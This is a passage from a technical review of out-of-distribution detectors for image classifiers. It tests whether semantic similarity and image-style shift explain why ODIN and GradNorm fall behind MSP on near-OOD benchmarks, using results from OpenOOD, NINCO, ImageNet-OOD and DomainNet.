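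Seleznova and colleagues attribute much of the variation to pre-training. They argue that broad pre-training favours detectors that measure how far an image departs from the training data, such as KNN, MDS and GradPCA, while detectors that rely on unusual network behaviour, such as ODIN and GAIA, do relatively better on networks trained from scratch. If so, whether a detector uses gradients matters less than what it compares the image with. GradOrth doesn't fit the pattern, since it uses training statistics but did badly on the pre-trained ImageNet network. The two ImageNet networks also differ in depth, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference in results.

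It is also unclear how much GradPCA gains from using gradients instead of features. It beats CoRP, which uses features, by 3.3 points on the pre-trained ImageNet network and 11.6 on the other, but trails it by 1.4 on a pre-trained CIFAR-100 network (94.0% against 95.4%). CoRP also differs from GradPCA in its non-linear step, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using gradients. A closer test would apply GradPCA's own procedure to the class means of the features.

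## Is semantic similarity the cause?

The evidence supports the view that near-distribution sets are hard for every detector partly because their unfamiliar classes resemble the training classes. There is weaker evidence that this resemblance explains why ODIN and GradNorm score below MSP on these sets.

### How resemblance could defeat the scores

Suppose a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K receives a photograph of a Galápagos fur seal. ImageNet-1K has a *sea lion* class, and both animals have flippers, whiskers and a similar body shape. The parts of the network that respond to these traits in sea lions also respond to them in the fur seal, so the photograph's feature vector is long and close to the sea lion mean. The classifier then puts most of its probability on *sea lion*.

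Each detector would fail for a related reason. GradNorm's score would be high because both of its factors would be high. The Mahalanobis distance would be small because the features would lie near a class mean. ODIN's input step would raise the confidence in *sea lion* about as much as it does for a real sea lion.

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, describe how a network could learn such features. If only one kind of animal in the training data has fur, the network can recognise it by the texture of its fur without using its shape. It will classify the test images well, but it will also misclassify any other furry animal as that one. Training rewards features that separate the known classes from each other, whether or not those features would separate them from anything else.

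Parts of this explanation have experimental support. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation in each of its four blocks of layers. Images of the other six classes produced much the same activations as familiar images in the early blocks, and differed only later in the network. Images of house numbers from SVHN produced very different activations even in the early blocks. A detector therefore has fewer differences to detect when a new class comes from the same source as the training data.

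The evidence on feature size is less favourable to the mechanism, which requires lookalikes to have features about as long as those of familiar images. Wang and colleagues used an extra trained layer to compress the features into two dimensions, then plotted them. Familiar images had longer vectors than images of held-out classes, both on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of bird photographs. The plots don't confirm the mechanism, but they don't refute it either, because a few lookalikes with long features could be hidden among the held-out classes, and the length of a two-dimensional projection is not the L1 norm that GradNorm uses.

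The remaining links are inferences from the formulas. The near-distribution comparisons described so far report final scores for GradNorm and ODIN, but not GradNorm's two factors or how much ODIN's perturbation step raised each image's score.

Even if every link in the argument holds, resemblance alone would not make ODIN perform worse than the same score without its perturbation step. If a sea lion and a fur seal have gradients of the same size, the step raises both scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. The step worsens detection only if gradient sizes vary for reasons unrelated to novelty, or if unfamiliar images have larger gradients, as in the example of the cat and the porcupine. The same applies to GradNorm's feature norm. Similarity can therefore explain why a gradient stops helping on near sets, but explaining why it hurts detection requires a further assumption about how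 gradients vary.

### Holding out one class at a time

The most direct test of the hypothesis keeps the image source fixed and changes only the class. Ahmed and Courville trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, leaving out a different class each time, and tested how well MSP and ODIN detected the missing class among the test images. They did the same with STL-10, another ten-class object-photo dataset, and with five groups of closely related ImageNet classes: hounds (12 classes), cars (10), snakes (9), spiders (6) and fungi (6).

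They report average precision instead of AUROC, arguing that unknown objects are rare in practice. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unknown. Average precision is the mean precision as the threshold loosens, with each threshold weighted by how many additional unknown images it catches. A random detector's average precision equals the share of unknown images in the test set, which is 10% when one class in ten is left out of training.

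| Training collection | Chance | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.00 | 34.92 | 36.63 |
| STL-10 | 10.00 | 21.07 | 22.27 |
| Hounds | 8.33 | 23.92 | 25.85 |
| Cars | 10.00 | 21.54 | 22.49 |
| Snakes | 11.11 | 18.62 | 19.18 |
| Spiders | 16.67 | 21.20 | 24.15 |
| Fungi | 16.67 | 42.56 | 44.59 |

Detection is poor in almost every case, and for snakes and spiders MSP is only a few points above chance. The known and unknown images come from the same collection, so a change of source can't be the reason. The settings can still differ between classes, though. Ahmed and Courville note that photographs usually show ringneck snakes in people's hands and race cars on race tracks.

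ODIN scores slightly above MSP on average in all seven collections, whereas it scores below MSP on OpenOOD's near sets. The settings probably explain much of the difference. Ahmed and Courville fixed the temperature at 1,000 and the step size at 0.00005, because they considered it unrealistic to tune on examples of the unknown class. If the pixel scales match, that step is 28 times smaller than the smaller of the two that Krumpl and colleagues tried under OpenOOD's protocol. With a step this small, ODIN's score is close to the top logit minus the mean logit. The result fits the earlier suspicion that a larger step makes ODIN perform worse, and it shows that ODIN doesn't always score below MSP when classes are similar.

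The results for individual classes fit the hypothesis better. ODIN scored below MSP on 13 of the 43 ImageNet classes, and 11 of those were among the 21 classes on which MSP did worst, including the beagle, the basset hound and the ambulance. On CIFAR-10, ODIN scored below MSP only on *automobile* and *dog*, the two classes that MSP found hardest. So ODIN tends to improve detection of classes that are already fairly detectable, but not of the hardest ones. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

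Similarity between classes can't fully explain detection performance, even within CIFAR-10. The similarity between cars and trucks is the same whichever class is held out, but MSP's average precision is 14.1% when *automobile* is held out and 27.2% when *truck* is. Its average precision also differs between *dog* (25.4%) and *cat* (38.1%). Detection must also depend on what the network has learned about the remaining classes.

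Ahmed and Courville also trained the network to predict how far an image had been rotated. The extra task raised MSP's average precision on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 40.2%, and from 38.1% to 53.1% when cats were the held-out class. ODIN improved by a similar amount. The classes were as similar as before, so the original network could have learned differences between them that it did not. On the five ImageNet groups, the task added less than two points to MSP's average.

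### Comparing more and less similar classes

Wang and colleagues' benchmark results allow a further test, this time with AUROC. Each row in the table below draws its known and unknown classes from the same image source. CUB is the bird part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, with its species sorted by visual attributes. The figures are averages over five runs, with a ResNet-18 for the first three rows and a ResNet-50 for the rest.

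| Known classes | Unknown classes | MSP | MLS | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six from CIFAR-10 | The other four | 91.78 | 92.54 | 89.77 |
| Four from CIFAR-10 | Ten from CIFAR-100 | 93.81 | 95.62 | 81.37 |
| Some from Tiny ImageNet | The rest | 79.82 | 81.31 | 80.96 |
| CUB birds | Less similar species | 88.11 | 88.29 | 86.24 |
| CUB birds | More similar species | 79.43 | 79.33 | 73.88 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB, Easy split | 80.16 | 80.28 | 74.56 |
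| ImageNet-1K | SSB, Hard split | 75.01 | 75.05 | 75.27 |

The bird experiment provides the best evidence that semantic similarity makes detection harder. When the unseen species are more similar to the training species, AUROC falls by 8.7 points for MSP, 9.0 for MLS and 12.4 for ODIN. Only the choice of species changes, so similarity explains the drop for all three scores, which in this experiment is largest for ODIN.

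But ODIN doesn't consistently lose more ground when the classes are more similar. On ImageNet, it trails MSP by 5.6 points on the Easy split and is level with it on the Hard one. This evidence is weaker than the bird comparison, because the ImageNet splits are based on total WordNet distance and have ID contamination. When Wang and colleagues trained the bird classifier with ARPL+CS, a method designed for unknown classes, ODIN's deficit was 9.7 points on the less similar species and only 5.9 on the more similar ones.

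The CIFAR rows are also evidence against a simple link between difficulty and ODIN's deficit. MSP detects the ten CIFAR-100 classes more easily than the four held-out CIFAR-10 classes, but ODIN's deficit is 12.4 points on the CIFAR-100 classes and only 2.0 on the CIFAR-10 classes.

Generalized ODIN fits the hypothesis better. In the same study, it beat MSP by an average of 3.8 points on six far sets for CIFAR-10. But it trailed MSP by 1.6 to 3.8 points on all four tests with held-out classes from CIFAR or Tiny ImageNet, where the known and unknown classes come from the same image source.

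### Lookalikes inside ImageNet

NINCO's hardest classes are mostly plausible lookalikes such as the fur seal, which supports the first part of the mechanism. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detectors, none of which uses gradients or altered inputs, on many networks and found that few consistently improved on MSP. Other kinds of detector can therefore also lose their advantage on NINCO.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* introduces a test set with even closer lookalikes, taken from ImageNet-1K's own validation images. ReImageNet, an earlier project that relabelled all 50,000 of these images, could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two trained annotators examined each of these using a language model's description, reverse image search results, the original label and two lists of ImageNet classes that it might be confused with. Where they disagreed, a third annotator joined them,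 and they dropped the image unless all three agreed.

The annotators accepted 655 images as OOD, found that 962 did show an ImageNet class, and could not decide on the other 980. The 655 images cover 522 classes. One, which ImageNet had labelled *electric ray*, shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. The annotators marked 358 of the 655 (54.7%) as fine-grained, meaning the object is closely related to the class in the original label, such as another breed of dog or another species of the same genus.

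These images went through the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector can gain little from differences in source. They are also an extreme selection, because human checkers had already accepted each one as a member of the wrong class.

The lowest FPR@95 across all combinations of the eight networks and 21 detectors is 64.4%, from a classifier on top of DINOv3, a very large network pre-trained without labels. EVA02-L has the best AUROC, 84.2%, compared with 96.7% on NINCO. Its best FPR@95 is 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. The sampling error in FPR@95 is at most about four points with only 655 images, far less than the gap from NINCO. The 21 detectors don't include ODIN, GradNorm or Generalized ODIN, so the results show how hard the images are but are only indirect evidence about those methods.

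Close resemblance doesn't account for all of this difficulty. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports separate results for the fine-grained images and the other 297, using eight vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names. With a softmax over the ImageNet names, the average FPR@95 is 83.1% on the fine-grained images, 75.6% on the others and 60.9% on NINCO. So even the images that are not close siblings of their original label are much harder than NINCO's. Some may resemble a different ImageNet class, and others may be hard for another reason, such as an object that is small or seen from an odd angle.

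### Do better classifiers detect new classes better?

If coarse features are the problem, a network with finer features should both classify known classes more accurately and detect unknown ones better. Vaze and colleagues argued that the two abilities go together, and their improved training raised both on small benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found the same positive relationship on small datasets but a negative one on large ones. They fitted these trends to only four training methods for each dataset size, two of which used extra outlier images, so the trends may reflect those methods more than accuracy.

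Accuracy and detection performance are closely correlated across the eight supervised networks in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. The ResNet-50 ranks last in both accuracy (84.9% on the corrected labels) and best AUROC (74.2%), while EVA02-L ranks first in both (91.5% and 84.2%). Most of the stronger networks were also pre-trained on far more images, which could have improved both figures. When Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture and training images fixed, they found almost no correlation between accuracy and detection.

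In a small example from Ahmed and Courville, masking a random square near the centre of each CIFAR-10 training image raised accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3%, while MSP's average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. That fall is within the variation between runs, but detection clearly did not improve with accuracy. A network can become more accurate by using background and texture more effectively, which doesn't help it to recognise a new animal in a familiar setting.

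### Can a network separate lookalikes at all?

A stronger version of the hypothesis is that similar classes are inseparable, so that no score could do much better. The vision-language models provide a test of this. A method called NegLabel gives the model a list of names for things outside the training classes, along with the ImageNet names. Each name t gets a weight a(x, t) = exp(similarity/0.01), where the similarity is the cosine between the image's vector and the name's. The score is the share of the total weight that falls on ImageNet names:

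s(x) = Σ_ID a(x, t) / [Σ_ID a(x, t) + Σ_neg a(x, t)].

Suppose a photograph of a fur seal has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea lion" and 0.33 to "fur seal", and all other names have negligible weight. If "fur seal" is not on the list, "sea lion" gets all the weight and the score is 1. If "fur seal" is added, with the same image and model, its weight is e³ (about 20) times that of "sea lion", and the score drops to 0.05.

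| List of outside names | Mean FPR@95, eight models | FPR@95, SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 77.8 | 71.8 |
| 5,000 dictionary words far from the ImageNet names | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| About 20 siblings of each ImageNet class, written by a language model | 58.6 | 51.3 |
| The 522 correct names | 13.8 | 6.0 |

With the correct names, SigLIP2-g accepts only 6.0% of the lookalikes, so its image vectors distinguish most of them from the ImageNet classes. A real detector could not use this list, since nobody knows in advance which objects will appear. The better kind of name depends on the images. Siblings do better than dictionary words on the lookalikes, but on the iNaturalist plants, which resemble few ImageNet classes, they give an average FPR@95 of 40.4%, compared with 1.2% for dictionary words. Near detection seems to require comparing an image with the particular thing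 it might be mistaken for, which neither ODIN nor GradNorm does.

The result doesn't directly apply to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. Vision-language models learn from huge numbers of images whose captions probably name many of these objects, whereas an ImageNet classifier was never trained to tell a fur seal from a sea lion. The best evidence for an ordinary ResNet-50 is still GROOD's result with prototypes built from test images, though that result may partly reflect image source.

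GradNorm can do well on held-out classes if the network's training suits it. Wang and colleagues also tested networks trained with Outlier Exposure, which teaches the network to give uniform predictions on extra images that serve as examples of unfamiliar things. With this training, GradNorm's AUROC was 96.6% on the four held-out CIFAR-10 classes, slightly above MSP's 96.3%, but only 60.6% on held-out Tiny ImageNet classes, where MSP reached 78.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of Outlier Exposure's success on existing benchmarks to extra images that resemble the test images, so the CIFAR-10 result may not extend to truly new objects.

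### Changing the score on the same network

The relative Mahalanobis distance, listed as RMDS in OpenOOD's results, shows how much a detector can lose through its formula alone. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, started by splitting the ordinary distance into separate contributions. If λ_d is the variance of the training features along direction d, and l_d is how far the image lies from the class mean in that direction, then

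MD = Σ_d l_d² / λ_d.

For a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images lay further out than CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, which still made up a large part of the total distance and obscured the difference.

For example, suppose 100 directions carry no information about novelty, and each adds a random amount to the distance, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, like the square of a standard Gaussian variable. The sum of these amounts has a standard deviation of about 14. If an unfamiliar class adds 9 to the distance along one other direction, this increase is smaller than the noise, and AUROC is only about 67%.

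The relative distance removes this noise by subtracting MD₀, the distance to the single Gaussian for all the training images:

RMD = min_k (MD_k − MD₀).

The two distances are nearly equal in directions where all the classes look alike, so they cancel out. In directions that separate the classes, the whole training set spreads much more widely than a single class, so the subtraction removes less. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the change raised AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, compared with 80.1% for MSP. Ren and colleagues conjecture that the 120 useful directions carry meaning, while the rest hold features common to familiar and unfamiliar images. On an artificial dataset they built this way, the ordinary distance reached 83.1% and the relative distance reached 100%.

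The gain is larger on ImageNet-1K. In the near-set results from Zhang and colleagues, the relative distance reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 44.6% to 23.0% on the same ResNet-50. About half of the ordinary distance's errors therefore came from the score, not from a lack of information in the features. The far AUROC also rose, from 74.25% to 86.38%, so the fault was not specific to similar classes, although it lowered AUROC more on the near sets.

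Variation in the length of feature vectors can also hurt detection. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports that the Mahalanobis distance performs very differently from network to network and connects this with large variations in feature length. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the distance consistently improved results across 44 networks.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* includes both corrections, which makes it possible to see what they achieve on close lookalikes. The table gives AUROC.

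| Detector | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.8 | 74.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 61.5 | 83.3 |
| Mahalanobis, vectors scaled to length 1 | 70.4 | 83.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 73.0 | 83.9 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, vectors scaled to length 1 | 74.2 | 84.2 |

On the ResNet-50, the two corrections together add 12.7 points and take the detector from well below MSP to slightly above it. On EVA02-L they add less than a point, because the ordinary distance already beats MSP by 8.9 points. Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast on CIFAR. With a vision transformer pre-trained on a large dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the ordinary distance scored 94.4% at detecting CIFAR-10 images, and the relative distance scored 93.1%. They suggest that fine-tuning leaves fewer directions without useful information. The pre-training data may also have included the CIFAR-10 classes.

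On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a better formula raises MDS to about MSP's level, but little further. The remaining difficulty affects MSP and the corrected distance about equally, and resemblance between classes is a plausible cause. ODIN and GradNorm perform worse than MSP with the same network and images, so their formulas must be the cause.

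## Do easy tests reward the detection of image style?

ODIN and GradNorm do worse than MSP on the near sets but beat it by four to five points on the far sets of ImageNet-1K. One possible reason is that far sets differ from ImageNet in source and style as well as in content. Textures, for example, consists of surface patterns, whereas most ImageNet photographs show an object in a setting. A detector that responds to source and style would do well on far sets without being any better at detecting new kinds of objects, and it would lose this advantage on a set that differs from ImageNet only in content.

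A small calculation shows what this covariate-shift hypothesis predicts. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to unfamiliar images, and each score is the sum of an amount for new content, an amount for unusual style, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If one group of images scores d higher than another on average, the AUROC for telling them apart is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose detector A adds 1 for new content and 0.5 for unusual style, while detector B adds 1 for new content and 1.5 for unusual style.

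| Images to flag | Images to accept | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class, unusual style | Familiar class, ordinary style | 85.6 | 96.1 |
| New class, ordinary style | Familiar class, ordinary style | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Familiar class, unusual style | Familiar class, ordinary style | 63.8 | 85.6 |
| New class, ordinary style | Familiar class, unusual style | 63.8 | 36.2 |

B has a large lead in the first row, which represents a far set, but no lead in the second, where only content changes. It also responds strongly to familiar objects in an unusual style. If those objects count as in-distribution, as in the last row, B ranks them as more unusual than the new classes and performs below chance.

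This explains why a detector would lose its lead over MSP, but not why ODIN and GradNorm fall behind it. Ordinary photographs also vary in style, and a detector that gives style more weight picks up more of this variation as noise. If the amount of unusual style has a standard deviation of 0.5 across images, the second row becomes 75.4% for A and 71.4% for B.

### New classes, new styles and both together

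The DomainNet experiment by Hsu and colleagues comes closest to this table. They tested their ResNet-34 on photographs of new classes and sketches of familiar ones, as described earlier, and also on sketches of new classes and on infographics and quick line drawings of both new and familiar classes. They counted a sketch of a familiar class as out-of-distribution, so a detector gets credit for flagging it. The figures are AUROC, averaged over three runs.

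| Test images | Classes | MSP | ODIN | DeConf-C | MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | New | 75.1 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 53.6 |
| Sketches | Familiar | 75.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 | 59.5 |
| Sketches | New | 81.8 | 85.7 | 89.1 | 60.4 |
| Infographics | Familiar | 79.6 | 82.7 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Infographics | New | 82.1 | 85.3 | 90.9 | 80.9 |
| Line drawings | Familiar | 78.8 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 67.4 |
| Line drawings | New | 80.5 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 66.1 |

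The most telling comparison keeps the 172 new classes and changes only the image style. Going from photographs to line drawings raises the score of MSP by 5.4 points, ODIN by 27.0 and DeConf-C, the cosine version of Generalized ODIN, by 27.6. ODIN goes from 5.2 points below MSP to 16.4 above it. Changing the classes within a style has much less effect. Among the line drawings, replacing familiar classes with new ones adds 1.7 points for MSP and 0.5 for ODIN. ODIN has little room to improve there, but among the sketches, where it has more, new classes add 6.3 points for MSP and 5.0 for ODIN.

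Both predictions therefore hold for ODIN and Generalized ODIN. They are more sensitive than MSP to a change of style, and they have no advantage when only the content changes. But the disadvantage on new photographs depends on the measure. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs, MSP and ODIN accept nearly the same share of new ones (84.7% and 84.6%).

MDS doesn't fit the pattern. It trails MSP on sketches, line drawings and new photographs, and beats it only on infographics of familiar classes and on random noise. On uniform noise, MDS reaches 99.8% and MSP 54.7%. MDS therefore responds very strongly to some changes in low-level statistics and hardly at all to others, so "sensitive to style" is too coarse a description. This version of MDS adds up the distances from several layers with equal weights, which may not suit a network trained on DomainNet.

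The experiment can't show which part of ODIN responds to style, because Hsu and colleagues combined a temperature of 1,000 with input perturbation and the DomainNet results don't include MLS, or ODIN without the perturbation. They also couldn't test GradNorm, which did not exist yet.

### The two shifts on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two shifts for networks trained on ImageNet-1K. For covariate shift, they used ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, two established datasets that show only ImageNet classes. ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and digital artifacts to the validation photographs. ImageNet-R collects drawings, paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions. The detectors had to distinguish these images from ordinary ImageNet photographs. For semantic shift, they used the Easy and Hard splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The table gives the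 AUROC for MSP on a ResNet-50 and the other scores' leads over it.

| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB, Easy | SSB, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.63 | 80.53 | 80.16 | 75.01 |
| MLS minus MSP | +3.29 | +6.18 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| ODIN minus MSP | −0.94 | +5.09 | −5.60 | +0.26 |

MLS behaves almost exactly as the hypothesis predicts for a style-sensitive detector, since it beats MSP on both kinds of altered image and has no advantage on new classes. ODIN fits less well. It is clearly more sensitive than MSP to artistic renditions but slightly less sensitive to corruptions, and it trails MLS on both. If the gradient step made ODIN more sensitive to style, ODIN should have beaten MLS on at least one of them. The high temperature more likely explains ODIN's lead over MSP on ImageNet-R, because ODIN at high temperature without the gradient step is nearly the same as MLS.

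ODIN's response to renditions also depends on how the network was trained. With the ARPL loss, which trains the network to keep familiar classes away from a set of learned reference points, ODIN scores 77.0% on ImageNet-R and MSP scores 78.7%. In the same network, ODIN trails MSP by 11.2 points on the Easy split and 3.4 on the Hard one. ODIN is therefore worse at detecting new classes here without being more sensitive to renditions, so a preference for style can't fully explain its lower scores.

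Wang and colleagues also list results for a DenseNet-121, but its MSP and MLS figures with ordinary training match those of the ResNet-50 to two decimal places, so they can't count as an independent measurement.

The large-scale comparison leaves out GradNorm, and GradNorm's results on small images are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, GradNorm averages 63.3% on six sets of house numbers, textures and scenes, compared with 78.7% for MSP, and it trails MSP on every set. Although these images differ from CIFAR-100 in style as well as content, the difference in style does not help GradNorm, at least on that network.

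### A set in which mainly the content changes

The Semantic Shift Benchmark contains some images of ImageNet-1K classes, so a small lead on it could reflect mistakes in the test set. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a cleaner set for the same purpose in *ImageNet-OOD*. They started with the same cleaned version of the full ImageNet database that supplied SSB-hard, so that the new images would come from the same collection process as the training images.

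They first removed the ImageNet-1K classes and every WordNet term above or below them. A picture labeled "frozen dessert", for example, may show ice cream, an ImageNet-1K class. Then they removed all living things, because WordNet's categories for them overlap in ways that its tree doesn't record. "Herbivore" is neither above nor below "cattle" in the tree, but its pictures include cattle.

Another rule excludes candidate classes that the classifier may already cover under a broader category. For example, a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably just an unusual animal. Yang and colleagues used the tree to find the broadest categories that would still separate the ImageNet-1K classes, and removed candidates that fell inside them.

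They chose the final classes by hand from those that share a direct parent with an ImageNet-1K class, as "food processor" does with "microwave". They left out pairs that people can't reliably tell apart, such as viola and violin. After about 20 hours of choosing classes and six hours of checking images, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes.

ImageNet-OOD has no animals or plants, so it contains nothing like the Galápagos fur seal. It is better suited to testing the effect of removing style differences than the effect of close resemblance.

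The main experiments cover nine detectors, none of which uses gradients, but an appendix adds GradNorm and ODIN on a single ResNet-50. The appendix tests ODIN with and without input perturbation, at a temperature of 1,000. The comparison set, OpenImage-O, is one of OpenOOD's far-OOD sets.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| ODIN without the step | 87.4 | 80.4 |
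| ODIN with a step of 0.0014 | 86.5 | 80.1 |
| GradNorm | 80.4 | 73.8 |

ODIN's lead over MSP shrinks from 2.5 points on OpenImage-O to 0.9 on ImageNet-OOD, as the hypothesis predicts. But ODIN does better without its gradient step on both sets, by 0.9 and 0.3 points. OpenOOD's results allowed only a rough estimate of the step's effect through MLS, whereas here the network, temperature and images are the same with and without the step. Whatever advantage ODIN gets from the style of OpenImage-O comes from its use of logits, and the gradient step slightly reduces it.

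GradNorm already trails MSP by 3.6 points on OpenImage-O, and it trails by 5.4 on ImageNet-OOD. In OpenOOD's far average, however, it leads MSP by 5.0 points on a ResNet-50. If the two networks behave alike, that lead must come from the two far sets besides OpenImage-O, the iNaturalist plants and Textures. Both are visually distinctive, which fits the hypothesis, but their content is also narrow and unusual, so the result can't separate style from subject matter.

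Detectors that don't use gradients show the same shrinkage more clearly. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, MLS beats MSP by 3.3 points on OpenImage-O but by only 0.7 on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's lead over MSP falls from 4.3 points to zero, and ASH's from 5.5 to −0.3. Detectors therefore commonly lose their advantage when style differences disappear, and this isn't specific to gradient-based ones. The comparison isn't a pure test of style, because the two sets also show different objects.

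Yang and colleagues tested more directly how detectors respond to style. They counted altered images of familiar classes as in-distribution and ImageNet-OOD as out-of-distribution, as in the last row of the calculation above. ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Detector | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| MLS | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
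| MDS | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| ViM | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |

Most of these values are below 50%, so the detectors usually rank a sketch of a familiar object as more unusual than a photograph of a new one. MSP makes this mistake too, but less often than the others. The experiment didn't include ODIN or GradNorm.

The sketches may be further from the training images than the new objects are, so Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1K neighbour, using the features of a network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They sorted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance and fitted a straight line to AUROC against distance for each dataset. For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept was 0.850 to 0.874 on ImageNet-R and 0.755 to 0.779 on ImageNet-OOD. The two datasets' intervals also didn't overlap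 for ViM and ReAct, but they did for MSP. So the newer scores respond more to renditions than to new objects even when this distance is taken into account, although another network's features are an imperfect measure of how different two images look.

They also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a sensible detector should perform at chance on every dataset. The detectors did score close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged strongly blurred ImageNet-C images as unusual and ranked noisy ones, along with ImageNet-R images, as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Differences in low-level image statistics can evidently change these scores without any learning, and ImageNet-OOD has few such differences for a detector to exploit.

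### Counting altered images as familiar

OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmark tests whether a detector can ignore changes in style and still flag new classes. Zhang and colleagues kept the standard benchmark's OOD sets and added to the ID side all of ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, plus 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over its 15 types of corruption and five levels of severity. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected test set for the same 1,000 classes, so its images differ from the originals only in how people gathered them.

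A style-sensitive detector should wrongly flag many of these images and so lose more AUROC than MSP. With the ResNet-50, however, MSP loses more. SHE, included for comparison, measures how well an image's features match those of the training images in each class.

| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
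| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

On the near sets, GradNorm loses 10.3 points and MSP loses 15.2, so GradNorm moves from 3.1 points behind MSP to 1.9 ahead. On the far sets, GradNorm loses 6.8 points and MSP loses 12.9, which more than doubles GradNorm's lead to 11.2 points. Under the simple form of the hypothesis, GradNorm does well on far sets because it reacts to style more than MSP does, so it should have lost more points than MSP.

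The full-spectrum figures mix ordinary and altered images, but one can estimate the AUROC for the altered images alone. AUROC against a pooled ID set is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. The pool has 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 altered ones, 30,000 of them from ImageNet-R. With only the altered images as ID, the estimated AUROC is about 47% for MSP and 53% for GradNorm on the near sets, and about 61% and 77% on the far sets. Neither detector separates altered images of familiar classes from near-OOD images much better than chance. GradNorm's advantage is mostly on the far sets, where it still separates altered images from images such as plants and textures.

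Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors lose more than ten points on the near sets, which they take as a sign that detectors tend to flag covariate-shifted images. Their main comparison doesn't include a full-spectrum score for ODIN, the detector that best fits this hypothesis on DomainNet.

Their data augmentation experiments give the hypothesis some support. If training on varied images makes a network respond less to style, a detector that relies on style should do worse on far sets. All six augmentation methods they tried lower GradNorm's full-spectrum far score, by 1.9 to 13.5 points, while five of the six raise MSP's. But the smallest drop comes with StyleAugment, which redraws the training photographs in other visual styles and so should have had the largest effect. Retraining also changes the size of the features, which GradNorm uses directly, and that could lower its score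 for reasons unrelated to style.

### Altered images are also harder to classify

Comparing GradNorm's loss with MSP's is not a fair test of style sensitivity, because corruptions and unusual renditions also make the classifier less accurate and less confident. Accuracy falls from 76.2% on the ordinary ID images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum pool, which implies that the network classifies only about 35% of the altered images correctly. MSP falls whenever the classifier becomes less confident, whatever the reason.

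Yang and colleagues provide figures from which one can estimate the size of this effect. If a is the classifier's accuracy on the ID images, then

AUROC = a · AUROC_correct + (1 − a) · AUROC_wrong,

where the two terms compare the OOD images with correctly and wrongly classified ID images. Against ImageNet-OOD, MSP has an AUROC of 86.9% for correctly classified images and 54.7% for misclassified ones. With an accuracy of 76.2%, the formula gives 79.2%. If accuracy drops to 54.4% and nothing else changes, it gives 72.2%. A fall in accuracy alone could therefore cost MSP about seven points, almost half of its loss on the full-spectrum near sets. This is only a rough guide, since the near sets contain different OOD images and the altered images probably also lower MSP among the correctly classified ones.

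GradNorm should lose less in this way because it is worse at recognising the classifier's errors. Yang and colleagues also ran a failure-detection test, in which a detector has to flag misclassified ImageNet images as well as images from ImageNet-OOD. MSP's AUROC is higher on this test than when it has to flag only new classes (86.8% against 79.2%), but GradNorm's is lower (72.2% against 73.8%).

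The product formula suggests why. GradNorm's output factor barely changes when the network divides its probability between two classes instead of favoring one. If blurring a photograph of a beagle divides the probability this way without also shrinking the features, GradNorm will rate the photograph almost as familiar as before.

GradNorm's smaller loss therefore has two possible explanations. GradNorm may be less sensitive to style than MSP, or it may be more sensitive to style but so much less sensitive to the classifier's uncertainty that it still loses less. The hypothesis could still hold under the second explanation, but no measurement of GradNorm's response to style with accuracy held fixed supports that explanation.

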